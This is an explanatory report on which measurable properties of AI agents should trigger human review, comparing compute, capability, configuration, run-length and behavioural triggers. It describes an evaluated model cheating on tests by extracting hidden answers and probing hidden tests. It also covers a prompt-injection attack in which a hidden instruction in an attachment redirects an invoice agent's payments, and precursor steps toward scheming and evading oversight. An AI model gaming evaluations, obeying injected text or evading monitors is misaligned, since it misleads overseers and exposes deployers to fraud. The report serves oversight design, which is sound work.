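# Property-based triggers for AI agent oversight: which observable properties should prompt review

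## What is an oversight trigger, and what does it mean to base one on a property?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and change the supplier's record. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. Checking every step would undo most of the savings in work, but without any checks, people would learn of mistakes only from the damage. Organisations therefore need a rule for when a person must check an agent's work.

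An oversight trigger is a rule that names a measurable condition and requires a person or an appointed body to carry out a review whenever that condition holds. The best-known triggers in AI policy are based on properties of the underlying model, either how much computation went into its training or what it can do when testers draw out its best performance. Triggers can also be based on properties of the agent as its owner has built and runs it, such as its permissions, how long it acts alone, or patterns in its behaviour. "Property-based trigger" is a descriptive label for these rules, not an established term from a single source.

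### Agents, harnesses and review

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even leading AI companies define it differently. OpenAI's definition emphasizes a system accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model directing its own process and tool use. A rule that simply applies to "agents" is therefore vague too, which is one reason to base oversight on something measurable.

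Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a more technical description in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Their agent contains a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from very large amounts of existing text. The model repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, and observes the outcome. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. Nobody can therefore list in advance everything the agent will do.

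A company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up orders and bank details in the company's records, and can make payments. It might open one email, find the matching order, find out that the delivery was short, write to the supplier and pay a corrected amount. The next email may lead to quite different actions.

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and permissions, and runs the loop. Usage of this term also varies. Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" mainly for the software that runs the loop and use "scaffold" for added tools and memory, whereas *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) counts permissions, memory, policies and the ways an agent can refer a matter to a human as part of the harness. The broader sense is more useful for oversight because a reviewer can inspect and change these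 parts. For example, two companies may use the same model for their invoices, but one harness may let it send money while the other only lets it prepare payments for a clerk.

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without human involvement. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes it from agency, defined as what the system can do. An invoice agent that can pay any supplier but asks a clerk before each payment has considerable agency and little autonomy. An agent that can only sort mail, but does so all night with nobody present, has little agency but considerable autonomy. An autonomous run is a stretch of actions with no human input, measured in number of actions or time.

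Deployment means using an agent on real tasks with real effects, with or without a public release. For example, a developer that uses agents to change the code of its own products has deployed those agents, even if no customer has access to the agents yet.

Review means a person or an appointed body examines an agent, or one of its actions, with the power to stop or change it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists forms of human involvement ranging from approving a plan or confirming a transaction to investigating an incident afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) ties meaningful oversight to people's ability to monitor agents in real time and override them, and warns that the speed and scale of agents make both difficult. Review of an action has to happen while the action can still be stopped or changed. If the invoice agent consults a clerk after it has sent the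 money, the clerk has received what *World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control". A monthly audit may still count as a review of the agent, since the auditor can reduce its permissions, but it comes too late to count as a review of last month's payments.

### The five parts of a trigger

Policy documents more often speak of thresholds than of triggers. In the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an intergovernmental organisation's account of an expert discussion, thresholds are predefined points above which further safeguards become necessary. The same account concedes that the terms have no universally accepted definitions, and that some people would treat the safeguards as a response to a threshold rather than as part of it. For oversight the response has to be part of the rule, since a number alone obliges nobody to do anything. A complete trigger has five parts:

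- the quantity that someone measures;
- the cut-off, meaning the value at which the trigger fires;
- the person, organisation or software that takes the measurement;
- the moment, or the interval, at which the measurement takes place;
- the review that must follow, including who carries it out.

Small choices within these parts can change the rule a good deal. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which one of the conditions for checking results is 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution within a session. The count excludes calls by the harness, duplicate events and time the agent spends idle or waiting for the user. Without those exclusions, an agent that waited six minutes for a reply would trigger the check even if it had done no work. In the fifth part of this rule, the agent itself carries out the check. That may well improve the work, but it is not a review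 in the sense above because no person or appointed body examines anything.

### Three places for a trigger

A trigger can apply to a model before its release, to a configured agent before it starts work, or to a single run or action while the agent is working. The people who can act, and what they can know, differ between these stages.

Before release, the developer usually knows little about the tasks customers will give its model. Three types of threshold apply at this stage. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the OECD account, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) assign a different role to each.

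A compute threshold fires when training a model uses more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds as an initial filter, since compute is easy to measure early but a very imperfect proxy for risk.

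A capability threshold is crossed when tests show that a model can do something that calls for extra protection, such as giving useful help with making a biological weapon. Several leading developers have built their safety policies around these thresholds. Koessler and colleagues regard them as the key trigger for additional safety measures, but whether they are enough for agents is disputed.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that use.

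Once a model has a harness and a job, there is more to examine. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this stage at ExxonMobil, their employer. Staff first rate what the agent is technically able to do, from C1 to C5, which limits how much autonomy they may consider. They then choose how much autonomy to allow, from A1 to A5, by weighing the potential impact, whether the agent's actions are reversible, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. At A3, an agent can carry out a task of several steps, but its actions must have human approval, be reversible or come with measures to limit the damage. At A4, nobody approves individual steps. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application goes back for redesign.

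The invoice agent would probably fall at A3 if a clerk confirmed each payment and at A4 if it made payments alone, because a bank transfer can be hard to recover. Zheng and colleagues apply their procedure to a data engineering agent already in use, which they rate as highly capable but deliberately hold at a lower level of autonomy. This is one company's account of its own framework. It shows that an organisation can separate autonomy from capability in practice, but not how much harm this prevents.

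Some triggers have to operate while the agent is working, because approval beforehand cannot settle everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers cannot list all the action sequences and failures of a system designed to be flexible, and that thorough testing of long sequences costs more than most deployers can afford. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to trigger review during the work. The designer can specify that certain actions always wait for a human, or the software that coordinates the agents can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. A fixed checkpoint on payments needs no judgement about what is unusual, but a request based on behaviour can cover situations the designer did not foresee, if the software detects them.

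### Capability is also a property

The label "property-based" is too broad, because what a model can do and the amount of computation that went into it are also properties of the model. The useful contrast is between what a model can do at its best in a test and three facts about a particular agent: what its owner allows it to do, what people use it for, and what observers see it do.

Zheng and colleagues note that human organisations routinely make this distinction. An accountant may be able to approve a large transfer and still need a second signature. Conversely, a less capable system may safely have more freedom if its scope is narrow. A test score cannot show either arrangement, because both depend on decisions made after the test.

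Triggers based on an agent's configuration are not fully separate from capability thresholds. Reid and colleagues observe that memory and planning modules can improve a model's performance, so a change of configuration may also change the agent's capabilities. The same system can also have both a capability threshold and a trigger based on permissions or behaviour. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in 2024, already provide for thresholds based on deployment contexts and safeguards as well as on capabilities and estimates of risk.

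### Three families of property

The candidate properties fall into three families. The first, configuration, covers what someone can read from the agent's set-up: its tools, its permissions, the data it can reach and the approvals it needs. The combination often matters more than any single item, which is the principle behind Meta's "Rule of Two" security guideline. An inspection on the first day may not remain valid, because an agent can gain new tools and channels during operation, which Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor.

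The length of an autonomous run is a separate family because, although it is a fact about behaviour, it can be measured without deciding which behaviour is suspicious. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes that developers or deployers declare how many actions an agent may take in sequence before a human must intervene. He reasons that actions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in a long sequence. He leaves open which actions should count, but suggests that the limit could cover only those with effects outside the agent. For the invoice agent, that could mean counting emails and payments but not internal reasoning steps.

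The remaining family, behaviour, covers what the agent does and in what order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* stresses that the significance of a step depends on the steps before it. Looking up one supplier's bank details is routine, but looking up four hundred and then writing to an unfamiliar address is not, even if the agent had permission for each action.

The table below applies one trigger from each family to the invoice agent. The cut-offs are invented for illustration.

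| | Configuration | Autonomous run | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Whether the agent both reads outside email and can pay without approval | Actions since the last human input | Whether the account to be paid differs from the one the company last verified |
| Cut-off | Both are true | 30 actions | Any difference |
| Who measures | The security team | The harness | Payment software outside the agent's control |
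| When | Before the agent starts work and after every change of permissions | After each action | Before each payment |
| What must follow | The finance director approves, restricts or rejects the set-up | The agent pauses while a clerk reads the log and decides whether it may continue | The payment waits while a clerk telephones the supplier on a known number |

A compute or capability threshold for the model might have led the developer to test the model more closely or add protections before release, but it would fire in the same way whether the customer later let the agent make payments or only sort mail. The company could also set a risk threshold, such as a maximum expected annual loss to fraud. But applying it would require a credible estimate of how often the agent will pay the wrong party, and a company that has just installed the agent has no record to base one on.

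Suppose a fraudster sends an attachment with hidden text instructing the agent to replace a supplier's bank details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that such an attachment is worse for an agent than for a system without memory, because the agent can retain it as well as act on it, which makes the fault persistent. The configuration trigger would have fired weeks earlier, and the finance director might then have required approval for each payment. If the director accepted the set-up unchanged, that trigger offers no further protection against this email. The run-length trigger may also fail, since reading the attachment, changing the record and paying could take fewer than ten actions. The count then returns to zero at the next human input, while the false details remain in memory. The behavioural trigger would hold the payment, as long as the agent cannot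 alter the verified account that the software checks against. It would not hold an inflated invoice from a dishonest supplier who gave the correct account.

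## Why not rely on capability thresholds alone?

Capability thresholds are the most common type in the safety policies of leading AI developers, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone who proposes a different trigger has to address the developers' reasons for choosing capability thresholds.

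### The case for capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a rough guide to capability, and capability as a rough guide to risk. Capability affects risk because many abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins.

Compute is the weaker guide because developers can improve a model without using more compute to train it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists cleaner data, fine-tuning after the main training run and access to tools as ways to do this, and notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size. (Cohere builds models itself, so it has an interest in which thresholds governments choose.) Developers can also let a model work longer on each task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training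 Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10<sup>1.4</sup>) as much compute during use to perform equally well. This substitution has limits, because performance eventually levels off and larger models gain more from extra work on long, hard tasks. A compute threshold can still pick out models for closer examination, but some models below it will be more capable than some above it.

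Risk is hard to estimate directly because there is little data from past incidents, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. A company or regulator first states how much harm it will accept. Analysts then trace the pathways from a capability to that harm, for instance from instructions for a biological weapon, through its acquisition and use, to deaths. Finally, they look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. The developer can then test for that level without repeating the whole risk analysis for each decision. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

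Capability thresholds can also warn developers before release, when there may be no customer's agent to inspect. Developers need this early warning because some safeguards against biological or cyber misuse take a long time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute and risk, but concedes that, used alone, they may not account for how people use a system after deployment.

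### One model in many agents

Capability thresholds don't account for how a model is used, which is a serious omission for agents. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) points out that the same language model can summarise articles and support clinical decisions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a military system that only scans and transliterates archive documents with one in active use for targeting. If both systems contain the same model, they fall on the same side of any capability threshold.

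Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research distinguish three factors outside the model. The deployment context is the combination of a task and the place where the system performs it. Affordances are the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an email connection. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. An agent without an email connection cannot email anyone, however well it writes. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials may be able to allocate itself computing resources or widen its own access.

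*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a framework for organisations that accounts for these differences, but it uses "capability" in a different sense, to mean something the assembled system can do, such as execute code or alter an agent's permissions. Systems with riskier capabilities receive more scrutiny. This trigger is based on configuration, so two agents that share a model can receive different treatment.

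A regulator relying on a capability threshold alone would have to choose between two errors. A low threshold would burden many harmless uses, while a high one would exempt a modestly capable model with access to a company's bank account. None of these sources measures how often either error occurs, but the underlying point is hardly disputed, since the developers' own industry body accepts it.

### The harness and the effort change the result

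A model's score on a capability test depends partly on the harness in which the tester places it, so the same model could fall above or below a threshold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The second harness also cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

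TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. With a threshold of 80%, Astra would be above the threshold in one harness and below it in the other. OpenAI had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Solving puzzles is not a dangerous capability, but a model that keeps track of its earlier reasoning would presumably also do better at a long cyberattack.

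The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model. In an experiment with 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold could reduce the number of tasks GPT-4o solved by four. By contrast, Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the amount of text the model processed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 in their study.

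Some benchmarks are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of the same models are across different scaffolds. Its estimates range from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark, where changing the scaffold can reorder the models, to 0.852 on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results. A regulator therefore cannot correct every score by a standard amount. The paper recommends either testing a model in several scaffolds or testing the model and scaffold as a unit. Testing them as a unit is sensible for agents, but it evaluates only one configuration of the model.

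Test results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and a low limit can hide what the model can do. In cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models solved around 8% of tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. Poor elicitation, or a lack of skill in drawing out a model's performance, can also hide its abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software benchmark of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

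A model that scores below the cut-off in testing may exceed it in use, because a customer may have a better harness and a larger budget than the tester. A score above the cut-off is better evidence of what the model can do, provided that it was obtained without cheating.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

That condition failed in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. An agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

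GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in METR's evaluation. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

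A rule could, for example, require review of any model with a horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. This cut-off is invented, but METR's estimates show how such a rule would work.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Side of a 40-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval reaches the line |
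| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval covers both sides |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Above |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving a software problem when it may only have found a flaw in the test. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

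Nobody knows which side of the cut-off the model falls on. A regulator could fix the scoring method in advance, and METR's usual method would put the model below the cut-off. That would make the rule predictable but would not improve the measurement. A more cautious rule might trigger review when the upper end of the interval reaches the cut-off. Here the upper end is 40 hours, so the outcome would depend on whether the rule was worded as "reaches" or "exceeds".

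Even without cheating, the test could not have measured a 40-hour horizon well. Its tasks take people between a few minutes and an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a 40-hour estimate is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. This was less of a problem with earlier models. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Cyber tests have the same problem. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its test suites, which extends to 12 hours. Testers can write longer tasks, but timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week.

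METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert judgement rather than the measured horizon. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

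A trigger based on the rate of detected cheating would not have needed an estimate of the model's time horizon. It would have its own problems, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But METR could still observe the cheating, which a reviewer would want to know about, even though it had difficulty measuring what the model could do.

### Gradual changes in how people use a system

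Sometimes people come to rely on a model in a different way even though neither the model nor its official category has changed. Engin and Hand propose "dimensional governance" to deal with this. An organisation would track three dimensions over time: who makes the decisions, how far the system operates without human intervention, and how people and institutions share responsibility for the outcome.

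Engin and Hand give the example of a hospital that introduces a diagnostic system as an adviser. Clinicians often reject its recommendations at first but later hardly ever do, so the system in effect makes the decisions, although the hospital still classifies it as advisory. The hospital could detect this change by measuring how often clinicians override the system. If the override rate fell from 20% to 2%, for instance, a trigger with a cut-off of 5% would prompt a review. Neither a capability threshold nor a trigger on permissions would fire, because the model is the same and the system has gained no new permissions.

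The override rate may fall because clinicians have stopped checking the recommendations or because the recommendations have improved. Reviewers would have to find out which, perhaps by testing whether clinicians notice known errors. Engin and Hand acknowledge that no standard methods exist for measuring a system's position on their dimensions, and responsibility has no obvious unit. Their article is a conceptual argument and includes no trial showing that such tracking would prevent harm.

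Dimensional governance still needs cut-offs. Engin and Hand compare it to credit scoring, where a bank keeps measuring the same thing but adjusts the score required for a loan as the economy changes. They warn that adjusting the cut-offs often would cause confusion and might be a reaction to noise. They therefore want to add dimensions to existing categories, such as the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, rather than abolish the categories.

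### Why capability still matters

Triggers based on configuration also have a weakness. An administrator can give an agent new permissions overnight, which may make last month's review worthless even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. Stix and colleagues describe capability as having some absolute limit, while affordances partly determine how close to that limit a system can get. Even an imperfect capability test therefore gives some idea of what might happen after the next change of settings. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at set intervals and whenever its risk profile changes, but the second safeguard works only if somebody notices the change. They also worry that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, in which case a more capable model's configuration would be less reliable.

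Theft presents a different problem. Koessler and colleagues include it among the risk factors that can lead from a capability to harm. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, obtains its capabilities without the original harness, approval rules or logs. The thief can then build a new harness with no restrictions, as can anyone who downloads an openly released model. Permissions inside the developer's own products are therefore a poor guide to how well the developer should guard the weights, or whether it should release them.

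Judging how serious a permission is also requires some idea of what the model can do with it. A weak model with permission to run code might delete the wrong folder, while a stronger one might be able to find and exploit a flaw in the company's network. METR focused its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on capability rather than alignment, meaning whether a model's aims and conduct match what people intend. It considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but expects alignment to become more important as capabilities improve.

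### Precursory capabilities

A possible fix is to divide capability thresholds into smaller steps. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes testing for "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model needs in order to have a more dangerous one. The paper compares these to the abilities needed to burgle a vault: a thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. The idea comes from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety.

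Their main example is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. They arrange its precursors in zones of increasing danger. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Later, it can reason about the need to undermine oversight. Next, it can achieve goals covertly and lie about its capabilities and goals. In a still later zone, it can achieve goals covertly and lie about its goals even under strong oversight. The zones follow this order because a model that cannot understand that others can affect it cannot reason about evading their control.

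Under this proposal, developers would inform a government AI safety institute as soon as their tests revealed a precursor. Pistillo and Stix object that such information often arrives much later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its account of the safety tests until August. Companies had already identified some simpler abilities as early warnings, but Pistillo and Stix want all developers to share a complete list that shows how the steps depend on each other. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests that standards bodies should draw up this list. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) presents the steps as finer tripwires for company safety policies.

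Additional steps would give developers and governments more time to prepare and make gradual progress in a model's abilities easier to see. They would not help with the hospital, where the model did not change, or distinguish two agents that share a model. Each additional step also needs a test, with a choice of harness and budget. In the scheming example, the final step is the ability to game evaluations without anyone noticing, which an ordinary test is poorly suited to detect.

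Researchers would also have to agree on the steps. The later *Loss of Control Playbook*, which Pistillo and Stix co-wrote, describes a capability-based approach to loss of control as intuitive but not actionable today. It finds no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, what they consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. For example, researchers disagree about whether a model must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a danger. Two capabilities may also be harmless separately but dangerous together, which individual thresholds do not usually account for.

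Stix and colleagues still regard an approach based on capabilities and behavioural tendencies as ideal. They recommend limits on deployment, affordances and permissions because decision-makers can apply these now, and they describe their approach as complementary. Their argument is specifically about loss of control, so it is a weaker objection to thresholds for risks such as biological weapons, where the harmful task is easier to specify.

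### Which trigger suits which decision

Compute thresholds are best for deciding which models to test, since a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists. Capability thresholds are better for decisions that affect every copy of the model, such as how well to protect the weights and whether to release it. Neither is enough to decide whether a company's invoice agent should be able to make payments without approval. That decision requires a trigger on configuration, which the company can apply without a laboratory. Changes that appear only during use, such as clinicians no longer overriding a system, require a trigger on behaviour or patterns of use.

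The results of one trigger can also affect another. If the invoice company replaces its model with a more capable one, the agent could do more damage even with the same permissions, so the configuration trigger should fire when either the model or the permissions change. A capability test may not establish how much more dangerous the new model is, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The finance director does not have to wait for an answer, because the company can require a clerk to approve each payment in the meantime.

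## What makes a property a good trigger?

An organisation could measure almost anything about an agent, from its permissions to the length of its messages. A property is a good trigger if the reviews it prompts prevent enough harm to justify the effort, and still do so once the people affected know the rule. Six criteria follow from this.

### Six criteria

A trigger should come with a stated path from the property to a harm. If an invoice agent reads outside email and can pay without approval, a fraudster's email can lead straight to a payment. An agent's tool count has no such path, since twenty tools for reading calendars are less dangerous than one for making payments. Reviewers can also use the written path to see what to look for.

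The property must be observable early enough before the harm for a review to change the outcome. A shortfall in the bank account is good evidence of fraud, but it appears too late. Some existing monitoring has this weakness. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, and that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported. But the monitor cannot stop an action, because it reviews actions only after they happen.

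Someone other than the developer should be able to check the measurement, because a company that earns money from an agent has a reason to conclude that the agent needs no review. The checker also needs access to the right data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. A trigger based on the length of autonomous runs would therefore rely on the customer's own logs, which an outside checker would need to see.

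The measurement should be hard to fake, and ideally the easiest way to avoid a review is to make the agent safer. For example, if permission to make payments triggers a review, an owner can avoid it by removing that permission, which also removes the danger. But if the trigger is a payment of $5,000 or more, the owner can split a $10,000 payment into five parts and avoid the review without reducing the danger.

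A good trigger property should give much the same result when the same agent is measured again. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models playing three different reviewers judge 125 possible actions of a coding agent. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among all three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Turan chose many hard cases, and human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. Still, the results of a trigger on "risky" actions would depend heavily on who applied it, whereas two people will rarely disagree about whether an action deletes a file.

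Lastly, the measurement must take little enough time and compute to run as often as the trigger requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that decides which actions of the company's coding agent to block. The software lets the agent read files and edit them within the project without any check. Most other actions get a quick yes-or-no check, and only those it flags get a slower check with written reasoning.

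Few properties do well on all six criteria. A count of actions is easy to measure and stable, but an agent's owner can easily keep it low. Whether an agent has exceeded its instructions is much more closely connected to harm, but it takes more work to judge, and people will disagree about it.

### Comparison with two earlier lists

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes criteria for choosing "tripwires", which are capability thresholds that can also require a developer to delay a model until strong protections are in place. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 to 2. Both works are about advanced AI in general rather than the set-up of a particular agent, and they only partly match the six criteria.

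| Criterion for an agent trigger | Closest criterion in Karnofsky | Closest result in Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated path to harm | Connected to a plausible threat model | Thresholds should be justified (1.42) |
| Observable before the harm | None, though the protections must be in place before deployment | Developers should test before deployment (1.46) |
| Checkable by an outsider | None | External actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) |
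| Costly to fake | None | Thresholds can lose their value once they become targets (1.20) |
| Stable when measured again | Description specific enough to guide the design of tests | Thresholds should account for uncertainties (1.38) |
| Cheap enough to run | None, and the most demanding tests may be costly | None |

Karnofsky's paper has no criterion for outside checks because it leaves enforcement and accountability aside. Two of its other criteria are much stricter than an agent trigger needs. The threat must have a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. The protections must also be difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt an easy protection without waiting for a tripwire. This last reason also applies to agents. If a company's agent makes only three payments a week, a clerk can approve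 all of them and the company needs no trigger.

The experts agreed more strongly with external verification than with any other statement in the survey. They agreed much less strongly that thresholds should be quantitative (0.62), and almost a third were neutral. A yes-or-no property that an outsider can check, such as permission to make payments, may therefore be better than a precise score that only the developer can produce. The experts also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which in the survey meant frequently updated. Frequent updates make a threshold less stable, so a company cannot easily compare this year's alarms with last year's. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and expert agreement is no evidence that a threshold prevents harm.

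### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth carrying out when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

P(harm given the property) × L × a > C

Here L is the loss if the harm occurs, a is the share of that loss a review would prevent, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay to harmless work.

Suppose one in 500 payments to a changed bank account is fraudulent, and the average loss is $20,000. If a call to the supplier prevents 90% of the loss, each call saves $36 on average (1/500 × $20,000 × 0.9), so a call that costs $6 is worth making. If the clerk calls the next day, when the bank can recover only 10% of the money, the expected saving falls to $4 and the call is no longer worth making, even though the evidence of fraud is the same.

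The rule is equivalent to P > C / (a × L). In this example, the clerk should call whenever the chance of fraud exceeds one in 3,000, so a trigger can be worthwhile even if nearly all of its alarms are false. Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to tripwires, arguing that protections should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits people lose when a developer delays or restricts a model.

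To compare cut-offs, an organisation has to add up each one's results over all cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) takes the benefit from the harmful cases the monitor catches, then subtracts the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. The best cut-off gives the highest total. Where nobody knows the costs, the paper suggests setting a maximum false-alarm rate and catching as many harmful cases as possible within it.

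That maximum can be far too high. *RESCUE* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail. The monitor caught 88% of failures at a setting meant to produce false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, but acting on the alarms would have been worthwhile only if that rate were below about 1%. With a second robot model, the actual rate was 7.04% and the limit was 0.45%. In a further test, the false-alarm rate was low enough for a monitor that caught every failure in time to be worthwhile, but using this one was still worse than using none because it missed some failures and caught others late.

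P and L in the decision rule are often guesses, and a large enough L can justify reviewing everything. Turan penalised approving a very dangerous action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. When a language model scored the risk of each action, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost all 125 actions to a human. Turan acknowledges that this result depends on the chosen ratio, so an organisation should try several plausible values and see whether its decision changes.

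### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A trigger that fires on 90% of the harmful calls and 1% of the harmless ones would produce 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.09%.

The organisation could apply the same trigger only to irreversible calls. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of calls on its public API, which here would be 8,000 a day. Assume they include 8 of the 10 harmful calls.

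| | All calls | Irreversible calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the trigger covers | 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful calls among them | 10 | 8 |
| True alarms | 9 | 7.2 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 80 |
| Precision | About 0.09% | About 8% |
| Harmful calls missed, out of 10 | 1 | 2.8 |

Precision improves because harmful calls are a hundred times as common among irreversible calls as among all calls. The same detector is used in both groups. It fires 90 times as often on a harmful call as on a harmless one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 90. Among all calls, the odds rise from about 1 to 100,000 to about 90 to 100,000. Among irreversible calls, they rise from 1 to 999 to 90 to 999, which is a probability of about 8%.

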